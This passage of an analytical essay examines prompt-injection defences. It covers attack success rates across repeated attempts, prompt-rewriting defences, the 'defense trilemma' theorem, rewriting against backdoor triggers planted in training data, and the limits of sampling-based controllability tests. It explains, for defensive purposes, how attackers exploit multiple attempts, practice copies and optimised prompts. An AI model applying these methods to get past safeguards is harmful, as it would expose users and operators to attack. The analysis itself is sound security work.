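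The fence also doesn't protect the hiring manager. The applicant wants a wrong "yes", which the application can print without leaking anything or making a tool call. Dongol excludes attacks that don't leak anything from the theorem's scope.

### How many attempts the attacker gets

In practice, developers measure how often injections succeed within a fixed number of attempts. Anthropic included such tests in its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5. *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) gives the success rates as 0.2% for a single attempt and 2.0% within 15 attempts, compared with 0.5% and 5.5% for the previous model, Opus 4.8.

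An attacker limited to 15 attempts can try only 15 strings, far too few for a search like that of Bhargava and colleagues. But the limit doesn't cover practice on another copy of the system, so an attacker who has access to one may use the first attempt on a string that already works there. The game of Villa and colleagues allows this kind of practice through its black-box capability and counts only the final attempt.

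Extra attempts can partly make up for not knowing the context. In the earlier example with three strings, an uninformed attacker with two independent attempts should try u1 and then u2. In either context, one of these strings fails with probability 0.1 and the other with probability 0.9, so the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.1 × 0.9, or 91%. Using u3 twice gives only 84%, even though u3 is the best choice for a single attempt.

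The success rate for one number of attempts doesn't determine the rate for another. If every attempt against Opus 5 had the same independent 0.2% chance of success, at least one of 15 attempts would succeed about 3.0% of the time instead of 2.0%. Rounding doesn't fully explain the gap. A likely reason is that some test cases are much easier to attack than others, so repeated attempts add little in the hard ones.

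The difference was much larger for Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model. VentureBeat reports that in one setting, without additional safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. If attempts were independent, at least one of 15 would succeed about 95% of the time, but the measured rate was 78.6% after 200 attempts.

According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, indirect attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 3.77% of the time on average in OpenAI's own tests. This per-attack average isn't comparable with Anthropic's 2.0%, which counts success within 15 attempts and comes from a different set of attacks.

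Attack success rates vary widely between models, even when each faces the same number of attacks. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* summarises independent results that the security company Gray Swan published in December 2026. Within 15 attacks, the success rate was 2.3% against Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 94.3% against Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL.

A low success rate per attempt may still be too high if the attacker can reach many people. If the 0.2% rate for Opus 5 held in ordinary use, one message sent to 10,000 users' assistants would succeed about 20 times on average. Limiting attempts per user would not prevent this, because each user's assistant receives only one message.

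A measured success rate of zero does not rule out successful attacks. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded against Opus 5 as a browser agent in 129 test scenarios. If the scenarios were a random sample, the true share of vulnerable scenarios could still be as high as 2.3% at the 95% confidence level. More failed attacks would lower this limit only for attacks like those already tried. Although 6,000 attempts to extract a secret from an assistant based on Opus 4.6 failed, Willison (2026) advised against deploying systems in which a successful injection could do irreversible damage.

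## Restricting prompts by rewriting them first

Models represent instructions and data in the same vector space, as Pant and colleagues stress, so a developer may prefer to change untrusted text before the model processes it. A program could delete suspicious sentences, paraphrase the text or replace it with a standard message. Let D(x) be the text that reaches the model when the attacker submits x. If D is an ordinary function, the attacker can still submit anything in U, but the model only receives texts from D(U), the *image* of D. With the defence in place, the reachable set is therefore

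R(x0, D(U), θ).

*LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) defines censorship as a map of this kind. Given a set P of permitted strings, the map returns a string x unchanged if x is in P and otherwise returns some string in P, so its image is exactly P.

### Fewer prompts and fewer outputs

Suppose output C of the toy model is harmful and the other two outputs are not. The table compares two defences under greedy decoding.

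| Prompt | No defence | D replaces "ab" with "b" | D deletes every a |
|---|---|---|---|
| (empty) | A | A | A |
| a | B | B | A |
| b | A | A | A |
| ab | C | A | A |

Both defences make C unreachable. Deleting every a also makes the harmless output B unreachable, because the model then receives only the empty prompt or "b".

The protection is weaker under plain sampling. Both defences lower the highest probability of C from 0.45 to 0.20, the probability that "b" gives, so an attacker with four independent attempts still gets C at least once 59% of the time.

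Rewriting can enlarge the reachable set only if D(U) contains a prompt outside U, since the attacker can already submit every prompt in U. For example, when the attacker may write at most one token, C is unreachable under greedy decoding, but a program that adds "b" after "a" would make it reachable.

In *The Hidden Cost of Prompt Injection Defense*, Hermon, Gupta and colleagues (2026) measured how often defences lose wanted content. In one example, a model has to translate product reviews that include a planted instruction to ignore the other reviews. The model should translate the instruction without obeying it, so a defence that removes it damages the translation. They call the rate at which a model does not obey such instructions its security, and the rate at which it preserves the content its fidelity.

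None of the 48 configurations tested scored high on both security and fidelity. Llama 3.3 70B had a security of 47.8% and a fidelity of 96.5%, while a version with SecAlign, a form of training against prompt injection, had 99.3% and 71.0%. Most of these defences change the model instead of the prompt, but a rewriter that deletes anything resembling an instruction would lose the same sentences. Some of the loss in fidelity was avoidable, since further training on the study's examples raised SecAlign's fidelity in editing tasks from 46.5% to 83.2% and security stayed above 99%.

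### Rewriting at random

If the rewriter is a language model that samples its output, D is a random map. The probability of a target is then an average over the possible rewritten prompts z, so it can't exceed the target's probability under the best z. But a rewriter that uses plain sampling gives every z a positive probability, so it doesn't strictly exclude any prompt.

In *Be Kind, Rewrite*, Halloran and Bhatt (2026) describe rewriting as a projection onto the set of benign prompts. They apply it to training data, in which an attacker may have planted examples that make the model misbehave whenever a certain trigger appears. They prove that a rewriter with access to similar benign examples is more likely to produce benign text than one without them, but not that either probability is close to 1. In tests with five attacks on four models, the average attack success rate was 74.6% without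 a defence, 40.2% with ordinary rewriting and 30.7% when the rewriter had benign examples.

A rewriter that preserves the meaning of a live prompt also preserves any harmful meaning in it. The audit *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026) found an average attack success rate of 16.00% with this kind of rewriting, 2.67 percentage points higher than with no defence.

Random changes can nevertheless provide a strict guarantee against small edits. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) studies safety detectors that judge randomly altered copies of a prompt. Two prompts that differ in only a few tokens often turn into the same altered copies, so the detector's average verdict can't differ much between them. The guarantee covered an average of 2.02 token substitutions for a detector based on GPT-4o, and 6.41 for one based on Llama-3-8B when the attacker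 could change only a region at the end of the prompt. Rephrasing a request usually changes many more tokens than that.

### The defense trilemma

These guarantees depend on treating similar prompts alike. The *defense trilemma*, a theorem from April 2026, concerns rewriters that always do so. It assumes a space X of prompts and a continuous function f, where f(x) measures how far the model's behaviour after prompt x deviates from what the developer wants. For a threshold τ, a prompt is safe if f(x) < τ, unsafe if f(x) > τ, and on the boundary if f(x) = τ.

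If X is connected, which roughly means that it is all in one piece, and contains both safe and unsafe prompts, then according to *The Defense Trilemma* no map D from X to itself can meet all of these conditions:

- D is continuous, so that it sends nearby prompts to nearby prompts.
- D leaves every safe prompt unchanged.
- f(D(x)) < τ for every prompt x.

To prove this, let S be the set of safe prompts, which are those with scores below τ. Since f is continuous, S is open, so all prompts close enough to a safe prompt are also safe. In a connected space, the only open sets that contain all their limit points are the empty set and the whole space. S is neither, so it has a limit point z outside S. There are safe prompts arbitrarily close to z, so f(z) can't be above τ. It can't be below τ either, because z isn't safe, so f(z) = τ.

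D leaves the safe prompts near z unchanged, so by continuity D(z) = z (this step requires X to be Hausdorff, a mild condition that every space with a distance satisfies). The model therefore receives z, which fails the test.

The simplest case is the interval from 0 to 1 with f(x) = x and τ = 0.5. D must leave safe prompts such as 0.49, 0.499 and 0.4999 unchanged, so D(0.5) = 0.5 because D is continuous. Above 0.5, D can map prompts back into the safe region. For example, setting D(x) = 1 − x for x > 0.5 sends 0.9 to 0.1 and makes every unsafe prompt safe, so the defence fails only at 0.5.

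The failure here depends on the strict inequality in the definition of safety. If a score of exactly 0.5 also counted as safe, D(x) = min(x, 0.5) would meet all the conditions. A developer could also accept a small loss and use D(x) = min(x, 0.4), which caps every score at 0.4. Among safe prompts, it changes only those that score between 0.4 and 0.5.

On other spaces, a margin may not help. Suppose the prompts fill a disc and the safe ones form a ring around an unsafe centre. A continuous D that leaves the disc's outer edge unchanged must have the whole disc as its image, by a result closely related to Brouwer's fixed-point theorem. The model can still receive every unsafe prompt, including the worst one. The trilemma covers both the disc and the interval, so a developer can't learn from it how serious the failure is.

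### Prompts near the boundary

Two stronger results concern prompts near the unchanged boundary prompt z. Both require a distance d between prompts. They also require f and D to have Lipschitz constants, L and K respectively, which limit how fast these functions can vary.

The *ε-robust bound* is

f(D(x)) ≥ τ − LK d(x, z).

The bound follows because D(z) = z, so the rewritten prompt D(x) is at most K d(x, z) from z, and its score differs from τ by at most LK d(x, z). On the interval, with D(x) = 1 − x above 0.5, both L and K are 1. The prompt 0.6 is 0.1 from the boundary, so its score after rewriting must be at least 0.4, and it is exactly 0.4. The bound limits how far below the threshold D can push a nearby prompt, but 0.4 is still safe. *Limitations & Counter-examples* acknowledges that the bound restricts the size of the improvement without ruling one out.

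The other result gives a *persistent unsafe region*, a set of prompts with positive volume that remain strictly unsafe after rewriting. It uses a further number, ℓ, the greatest change in score per unit of distance between any prompt and its rewritten version. D can move x by at most (K + 1) d(x, z), so it can lower the score by at most ℓ(K + 1) d(x, z). A prompt therefore stays unsafe if

f(x) > τ + ℓ(K + 1) d(x, z).

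For example, let τ = 0.5, ℓ = 0.1 and K = 2. A prompt that scores 0.9 and is at a distance of 0.2 from z still scores at least 0.84 after rewriting. If one prompt satisfies the inequality strictly, all prompts close enough to it do too, so the result gives a region instead of a single point.

The added condition is hard to meet because the score has to rise steeply from z to x but change little in the directions in which D moves prompts. In the example, the score rises by an average of 2 per unit of distance from z to x, at least twenty times as fast as along any of D's moves. If D's moves include the steepest changes in score, then ℓ = L and no prompt can meet the condition. On the interval, ℓ is 1 for every D that changes anything, so there is no persistent region.

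At the other extreme, a D that changes nothing has ℓ = 0, and the theorem implies that every unsafe prompt stays unsafe, which is true but unhelpful. The theorem can thus be used to identify rewriters that make the wrong kind of change, and a developer who knows which changes lower the score can avoid building such a rewriter.

### From strings to a connected space

Real prompts are sequences of tokens, and no sequence lies between two that differ by one token. If distance is the number of edits, the set V* of token sequences isn't connected, and every map on it is continuous. A program that leaves all safe prompts unchanged and replaces every other prompt with the same harmless greeting would meet all three conditions of the trilemma.

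*Formal Framework* responds that real defences are effectively continuous, because they use classifiers with continuous scores or rewrite prompts in a vector space. But a classifier that blocks prompts changes its decision abruptly at some cut-off score, and a rewriter that works with vectors must eventually choose discrete words. The theorem fits soft prompts better, since they form a connected space, but ordinary users can't submit them.

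The researchers also argue from finite observations in *Continuous Relaxation (Tietze Bridge)*. Suppose someone has scored finitely many prompts, at least one of them safe and one unsafe, and represents them as points in a connected space with a distance. By the Tietze extension theorem, some continuous function on the whole space agrees with all the observed scores. There are infinitely many such functions, and the trilemma applies to each. The researchers conclude that the impossibility follows from the data, however one scores the other points.

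*From Discrete to Continuous* includes an example with four prompts, whose scores are 0.12, 0.30, 0.76 and 0.95, and a threshold of 0.50. We can place each prompt at its score on the interval from 0 to 1 and again use f(x) = x. The map D(x) = min(x, 0.30) is continuous, leaves both safe prompts unchanged and sends both unsafe ones to 0.30. After rewriting, no point on the interval has a score above 0.30.

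It falls outside the theorem because it changes the points between 0.30 and 0.50, where there are no observed prompts. The theorem applies only to maps that leave unchanged every point that f scores as safe, including points that correspond to no text. So the page's claim that one safe and one unsafe prompt are enough to extend the impossibility to every continuous defence is too strong. The boundary point whose existence the theorem proves need not correspond to any text either. The extension argument shows that a continuous model can fit any such set of scores, but it provides no evidence that a defence fails on a real prompt.

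*Discrete Impossibility* presents a version for finite sets, which doesn't require continuity. If D leaves safe prompts unchanged and maps every prompt to a safe one, it must map two different prompts to the same one. If u is an unsafe prompt and v = D(u), then v is safe, so D(v) = v, and D maps both u and v to v. The toy defence that replaces "ab" with "b" is an example.

This result allows a complete defence that leaves every safe prompt unchanged, although the paper describes it as the same impossibility. The defence only has to remove the difference between an attack and some harmless prompt, which is the purpose of rewriting. As the paper points out, a developer who wants to detect attacks must therefore examine prompts before D changes them.

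The theorems were verified with Lean 4, a proof checker. This is good evidence that the conclusions follow from the assumptions, but it can't establish that real prompts and defences satisfy those assumptions.

### Rejecting prompts and checking outputs

The theorem also doesn't cover a defence that may reject prompts, because D must always return a prompt in X. On the interval, a program can pass on every safe prompt (those below 0.5) unchanged and reject the rest. Checks on the model's output and changes to the model itself are outside the theorem too. Even where the theorem applies, the boundary prompt may do no harm, for example if a score of exactly τ corresponds to a slightly awkward but harmless answer.

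A program that rejects prompts still has to recognise the unsafe ones, and the trilemma doesn't cover how difficult that is. Glukhov and colleagues consider prompts that describe computer programs and are allowed or rejected according to what the program would do. Rice's theorem implies that no algorithm can decide this correctly in every case. They acknowledge that the theorem doesn't strictly apply to real computers, which have limited memory, but checking what a program does is also difficult in practice. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves under cryptographic assumptions that, for some language models, no input filter that runs much faster than the model can reliably distinguish harmful prompts from innocent ones.

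A developer can avoid the recognition problem by accepting only prompts from a fixed list. Glukhov and colleagues note that such a list rules out unexpected results but makes the model less useful. Anyone whose question isn't on the list gets no answer. With 500 approved prompts and greedy decoding, 500 runs are enough to find every output a user can obtain, provided the imposed text stays the same.

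## Measuring control with ordinary requests

When there are too many permitted prompts to test them all, a developer can test a random sample. Cheng and colleagues built *GenCtrl*, a framework with an open-source toolkit, on this idea. Their experiments use ordinary requests, such as one for a story that is 30% formal. They derive how many samples are needed for a chosen level of confidence, and the method needs no access to a model's weights. The results apply only to the kind of request sampled.

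### Values reachable from most contexts

A conversation begins with a starting context x0, and the user and the model then take turns. The readout converts each reply into a measured value, such as its length in characters or a formality score between 0 and 1. The reachable set for x0 now depends on the turn as well as the permitted inputs, and the controllable set contains the values reachable from every starting context. If there are only two starting contexts, and a user can get replies of 2, 3 or 5 characters from one and 3, 5 or 8 characters from the other, the controllable set is {3, 5}.

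Under this definition, a single unusual context can exclude a value, so Cheng and colleagues let a share α of contexts fail. A value is in the *α-controllable set* if it is reachable from at least 1 − α of the contexts, weighted by how often each occurs. For example, when α = 0.1, the value must be reachable from at least 90% of contexts, weighted in this way.

There are only countably many texts, so most numbers between 0 and 1 are not the formality score of any text, and a target of exactly 0.3 might be unreachable for that reason alone. For continuous scores like this, *coarse-grained reachability* divides the range into N bins and requires reaching only the target's bin, not the exact score. With a tolerance γ of 0.1, scores from 0 to 1 fall into ten bins. Categories such as "toxic" and "not toxic" don't need binning.

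The final estimate counts more of the range as reached than the bins suggest, because it includes every value within γ of an observed score. One observation can therefore cover an interval 0.2 wide, and five replies with scores of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 would cover the whole range.

### How many requests to sample

The experimenter chooses a probability distribution over inputs, draws m sequences of inputs from it and runs the model on each from the same context. The method ignores any bin whose total probability under this procedure is below a cutoff p. The first theorem gives the m needed to find all the other bins.

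If a bin has a probability of at least p, one sample misses it with probability at most 1 − p, and m independent samples all miss it with probability at most (1 − p)^m. There are at most N such bins, so the probability of missing any of them is at most N(1 − p)^m. This is no more than a chosen error probability δ_R if

m ≥ ln(δ_R/N) / ln(1 − p).

The theorem also requires m to be at least N. With ten bins, p = 0.01 and δ_R = 0.001, the formula gives 917 samples.

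The number of bins has little effect on how many samples are needed. A hundred bins would need 1,146 samples at the same cutoff, whereas lowering the cutoff p to 0.001 with ten bins would need 9,206. Covering rare outputs therefore takes many more samples than making fine distinctions between common ones.

Cheng and colleagues tested the theorem by measuring the formality of text from Google's four-billion-parameter Gemma3-4B. They used 10,000 replies to approximate the true distribution and repeated the estimate 200 times for various sample sizes. For their settings, the theorem gives a sample size of 104, but about 40 samples were enough in practice.

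In another example, they ask whether prompting can bring a model's toxicity score into the range from 0 to 0.4. With eight bins, p = 0.001 and an error probability of 0.05, they say 2,204 samples are required, but their formula gives 5,073. They appear to have used a base-10 logarithm in the numerator and a natural one in the denominator. With 2,204 samples, the bound on the probability of missing a bin is about 0.88 instead of 0.05, so a developer who copied the example would have almost no guarantee.

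### How many starting contexts to sample

To estimate the controllable set, the method draws k starting contexts, estimates the reachable set for each and keeps only the values that appear in all k estimates. A value that is reachable from fewer than 1 − α of contexts should survive this process with probability below (1 − α)^k. The second theorem requires

(1 − α)^k ≤ ε × δ_C.

Here ε is the error the experimenter will tolerate, with each wrongly included bin weighted by the share of contexts that reach it. The probability of exceeding ε may be at most δ_C. If α = 0.1 and ε = δ_C = 0.05, then 57 contexts are enough, because 0.9^57 is about 0.00246 and the limit is 0.0025. At 917 samples per context, the experiment takes 52,269 conversations.

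The guarantee also depends on all 57 reachable sets being adequate. The theorem puts the joint confidence at no less than

(1 − δ_C) × (1 − δ_R)^k = 0.95 × 0.999^57 ≈ 0.90.

This is why δ_R has to be so small. Setting δ_R to 0.05 would reduce the samples per context from 917 to 528, but the guaranteed confidence would fall to 0.95^58, or about 0.05. The toolkit avoids this problem by choosing δ_R and δ_C together to reach a given overall confidence with the fewest conversations.

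The proof has a gap because it treats each estimated reachable set as exactly right, although the first theorem only ensures that the estimate leaves nothing out. The estimate may also include bins with a probability just below p. Suppose a bin has probability 0.011 from half of the contexts and 0.009 from the other half. With p = 0.01, it counts as reachable from only half of them and should be excluded. But 917 samples from any context will almost certainly include it, so it appears in the estimates for all 57 contexts about 99% of the time. In this case the guarantee being proved is false. The error does little harm, though, because users can still get the value from every context at a rate close to the cutoff.

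### Values that the estimate wrongly drops

The estimate can also leave out values that belong in the α-controllable set, and this error matters more. Cheng and colleagues say this never happens, but the intersection removes a value if it is unreachable from even one sampled context, although α was introduced to allow some failures. A value reachable from 95% of contexts belongs in the set when α = 0.1, but it remains in the intersection of 57 sampled contexts only about 5% of the time. For a value reachable from 99% of contexts, the figure is about 56%.

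Their own example, with four starting contexts and four sentence lengths, illustrates the problem. Each length is reachable from exactly three of the contexts, so all four lengths are in the α-controllable set when α = 0.25. But the intersection of the four reachable sets contains none of them, because each length is unreachable from one context.

A high estimate is therefore good evidence of control over the sampled contexts, while a low one may result from a few failures. Reporting the share of contexts that reached each value would be more informative, and the experiments already produce the data for this.

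### Asking for a given formality

The main experiment used three small open models trained to follow instructions: SmolLM3-3B, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B. Cheng and colleagues had another model write conversation openings to use as starting contexts. They then asked each model for a story with a formality drawn uniformly between 0% and 100%, and a separate neural network scored the formality of the reply. If the score missed the target, the model automatically received the requested and actual scores with a request to try again, for up to five turns in total.

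In one version of the experiment, the first request included five sample sentences, labelled 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% formal. The other version had no examples. Each model had 12,444 conversations per version, with 204 requests from each of 61 contexts. The settings were α = 0.1 and p = 0.05, with an overall confidence of 95%.

Without examples, none of the models was fully controllable within five turns, although their controllable sets grew over the conversation. All three tended to write too formally. With five examples, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B covered the whole range by the fifth turn, while SmolLM3-3B covered 57% of it. One turn with examples gave wider coverage than five turns of feedback without them for Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B, but narrower coverage for SmolLM3-3B.

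Much of the measured control may have come from the examples. In three conversations that Cheng and colleagues print in full, Qwen3-4B mostly started from the example sentence whose score was closest to the requested one and changed a few words. If the scorer gave the five example sentences the same scores as their labels, a model that only copied them would cover 80% of the range, because every value within 0.1 of a score counts as reached.

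Feedback often failed to bring the models closer to the target. When asked for 96.31% formality, Qwen3-4B first gave an answer that scored 99.72%. After four corrections, it repeated an earlier answer, "Kindly proceed to the designated location at once." All the scores were within the request's tolerance, so this conversation still counts towards coverage.

Cheng and colleagues tried three other tasks: writing a string of 1 to 10 characters, writing a sentence with an average word length between 2 and 10 letters, and producing an even or odd number. The table gives the share of values in the estimated controllable set after five turns, with five examples. The figures are for greedy decoding, with those for sampling in brackets.

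| Task | SmolLM3-3B | Qwen3-4B | Gemma3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formality | 0.57 (0.68) | 1.00 (1.00) | 1.00 (1.00) |
| String length | 0.40 (0.40) | 0.50 (0.50) | 0.80 (0.80) |
| Average word length | 0.18 (0.51) | 0.07 (0.09) | 0.61 (0.64) |
| Even or odd number | 0.00 (1.00) | 1.00 (1.00) | 0.50 (1.00) |

No model did best on every task. The results also depend on how the experimenters wrote the prompts. In the word-length task, four of the five example sentences average between 3 and 4 letters per word, and the fifth, labelled as 10, averages 9. This may partly explain why the models did badly when asked for long words.

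Some of the low figures probably reflect the strict intersection. Qwen3-4B usually wrote strings of the requested length regardless of context, but its coverage was only 0.50. A model that could produce each length from 99% of contexts would have an expected coverage of about 0.54 after 61 contexts.

Coverage never fell when the models sampled their answers, even though the answers followed the requests less closely. A value stays in the estimate if each context produces it just once, even by chance. Cheng and colleagues conclude that the decoder did not affect the general pattern, but SmolLM3-3B's coverage in the even-or-odd task rose from zero to one with sampling.

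The evidence from sampled decoding is also weaker. The paper reports using ten conversations per context for string length and two for even or odd numbers, under both greedy and sampled decoding. These sample sizes equal the number of possible requests in each experiment. Under greedy decoding, running each request once gives the exact reachable set, so the first theorem isn't needed. Under sampling, the same request can lead to different answers, and with p = 0.05 the theorem requires more than a hundred conversations per context at the confidence level used in the formality experiment.

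### Reaching a value and getting the one requested

A user normally wants the value they asked for. Cheng and colleagues call the agreement between requests and results *calibration*, and treat it separately from controllability. They measure calibration with two correlations and the mean absolute error, which is the average distance between the requested value and the measured one. In *What's Producible May Not Be Reachable*, Vafa, Bentley and colleagues make a related distinction between what a model can produce and whether a user can get an output that meets a particular goal.

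A model can be fully controllable but badly calibrated. Suppose formality is scored from 0 to 1, and a model always writes text with formality 1 − r when the user requests r. Every value is reachable, but the mean error for uniformly drawn requests is 0.5. A user who noticed the reversal could get any value v by requesting 1 − v, so poor calibration may only inconvenience an attacker.

Qwen3-4B was the best calibrated of the three models on formality with five examples. Cheng and colleagues averaged its error over all requests for each starting context, and the median of these averages was 0.09. Gemma3-4B had the same coverage but followed the requests less closely.

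They also compared five Qwen3 models, ranging from 0.6 billion to 14 billion parameters, this time without examples. Coverage of the formality range rose with size up to the largest model. Calibration improved most between 0.6 billion and 1.7 billion parameters and changed little beyond 4 billion. These conversations lasted five turns according to the text but one according to the figure caption, so it isn't clear how much feedback the models received.

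Even the largest model had a mean error of about 0.25. Cheng and colleagues compare this with one third, the expected error if formality were random and unrelated to the request. But a model that always wrote text with a formality of 0.5, whatever the request, would also have a mean error of 0.25, though it could reach only a small part of the range. The error alone can't show whether a model responds to requests, so the correlations and the coverage are also needed.

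Good average calibration doesn't guarantee controllability either. When asked for an even or odd number, SmolLM3-3B usually gave the right kind. Its coverage was still zero because, for each kind, there was at least one starting context from which the model never produced it. The Decoder's *Apple study reveals AI controllability is fragile and varies wildly by task* overstates this result when it says the model failed completely at the task.

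The gap between responding to a request and meeting it accurately was clearest in image generators. In tests requesting 0 to 20 objects of a given type, FLUX-s generally drew more objects when asked for more, with correlations above 0.9. But for the median of 80 object types, its mean error was 3.52 objects. The models tested had more trouble placing an object in a requested part of the image.

FLUX-s and another model, SDXL, covered the full range of colour saturation, but the correlation between requested and actual saturation was below 0.1. Cheng and colleagues describe saturation as not controllable in their main text, but call these two models theoretically controllable in their appendix. The appendix is right under their definition, which only requires that some request lead to each value.

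The study tested language models with at most 14 billion parameters. The Decoder points out that the study left out larger models widely used at the time, such as GPT-5. So the results are better evidence that control varies between tasks than of how well current commercial models follow such requests.

### Typical requests and the worst one

The sampling method estimates what happens on average over a chosen distribution of inputs. A security claim usually concerns the most effective input an attacker could submit. For a target T and a distribution q over the inputs, the two conditions are

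average over u drawn from q of P(T | x0, u) ≥ p

and

max over u in U of P(T | x0, u) ≥ θ.

Because an average can't exceed the maximum, a target that meets the first condition also meets the second at θ = p, provided that q only produces inputs from U. But a target can fail the first condition and still meet the second at a threshold close to 1.

Suppose one request in a million makes a model give a harmful answer every time, and no other request does. The average probability of the harmful answer is 10^−6, so a cutoff of p = 0.01 excludes that answer. The 917 samples for one context would include the dangerous request less than 0.1% of the time. The theorem would still be correct, since it doesn't cover outputs with a probability below p, but an attacker who knew the request would succeed every time.

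Cheng and colleagues' theorem supports the conclusion that, when a target lies outside the estimated set, the chosen distribution of requests produces some part of the target with a probability below p. They write that such a target is unreachable with probability at least 1 − δ, which is too strong if "unreachable" means that no permitted input produces the target.

Lowering p helps only if the dangerous request has a reasonable chance of appearing in the sample. With ten bins and δ_R = 0.001, a cutoff of p = 10^−6 requires about 9.2 million samples per context. If q never produces the request, no sample size is enough. In the formality experiment, for example, the first request always followed a fixed template in which only the percentage changed. All later messages were automatic, so the sample could never include strings of odd tokens that an optimised search might find.

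Under sampled decoding, the average also combines randomness in the choice of request with randomness in the model's output. An average probability of 0.01 can mean that every request produces the target 1% of the time, or that 1% of requests produce it every time. In the first case an attacker has to keep trying, while in the second an attacker who finds one successful request can reuse it.

Intersecting the reachable sets is also a problem for security. Intersection suits a useful feature, which should work in nearly every conversation, but a harmful output is dangerous even if an attacker can get it from only a few contexts. If a harmful answer were reachable from 80% of contexts, it wouldn't belong to the α-controllable set with α = 0.1, and an experiment with 57 contexts would almost certainly remove it from the estimate. A developer worried about harm should use the union of the reachable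 sets, which includes every value found from at least one context.

Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantees don't carry over to a different input distribution, readout or set of starting contexts. They say that whoever runs the test is responsible for choosing these, and suggest that future work could estimate reachable sets under adversarial inputs.

A developer could do this by drawing prompts from an automated attack program. If a series of these prompts all failed, that would put an upper bound on the success rate only for attacks of the kind tried, as with the browser tests of Opus 5. The program's best prompt might still succeed every time.
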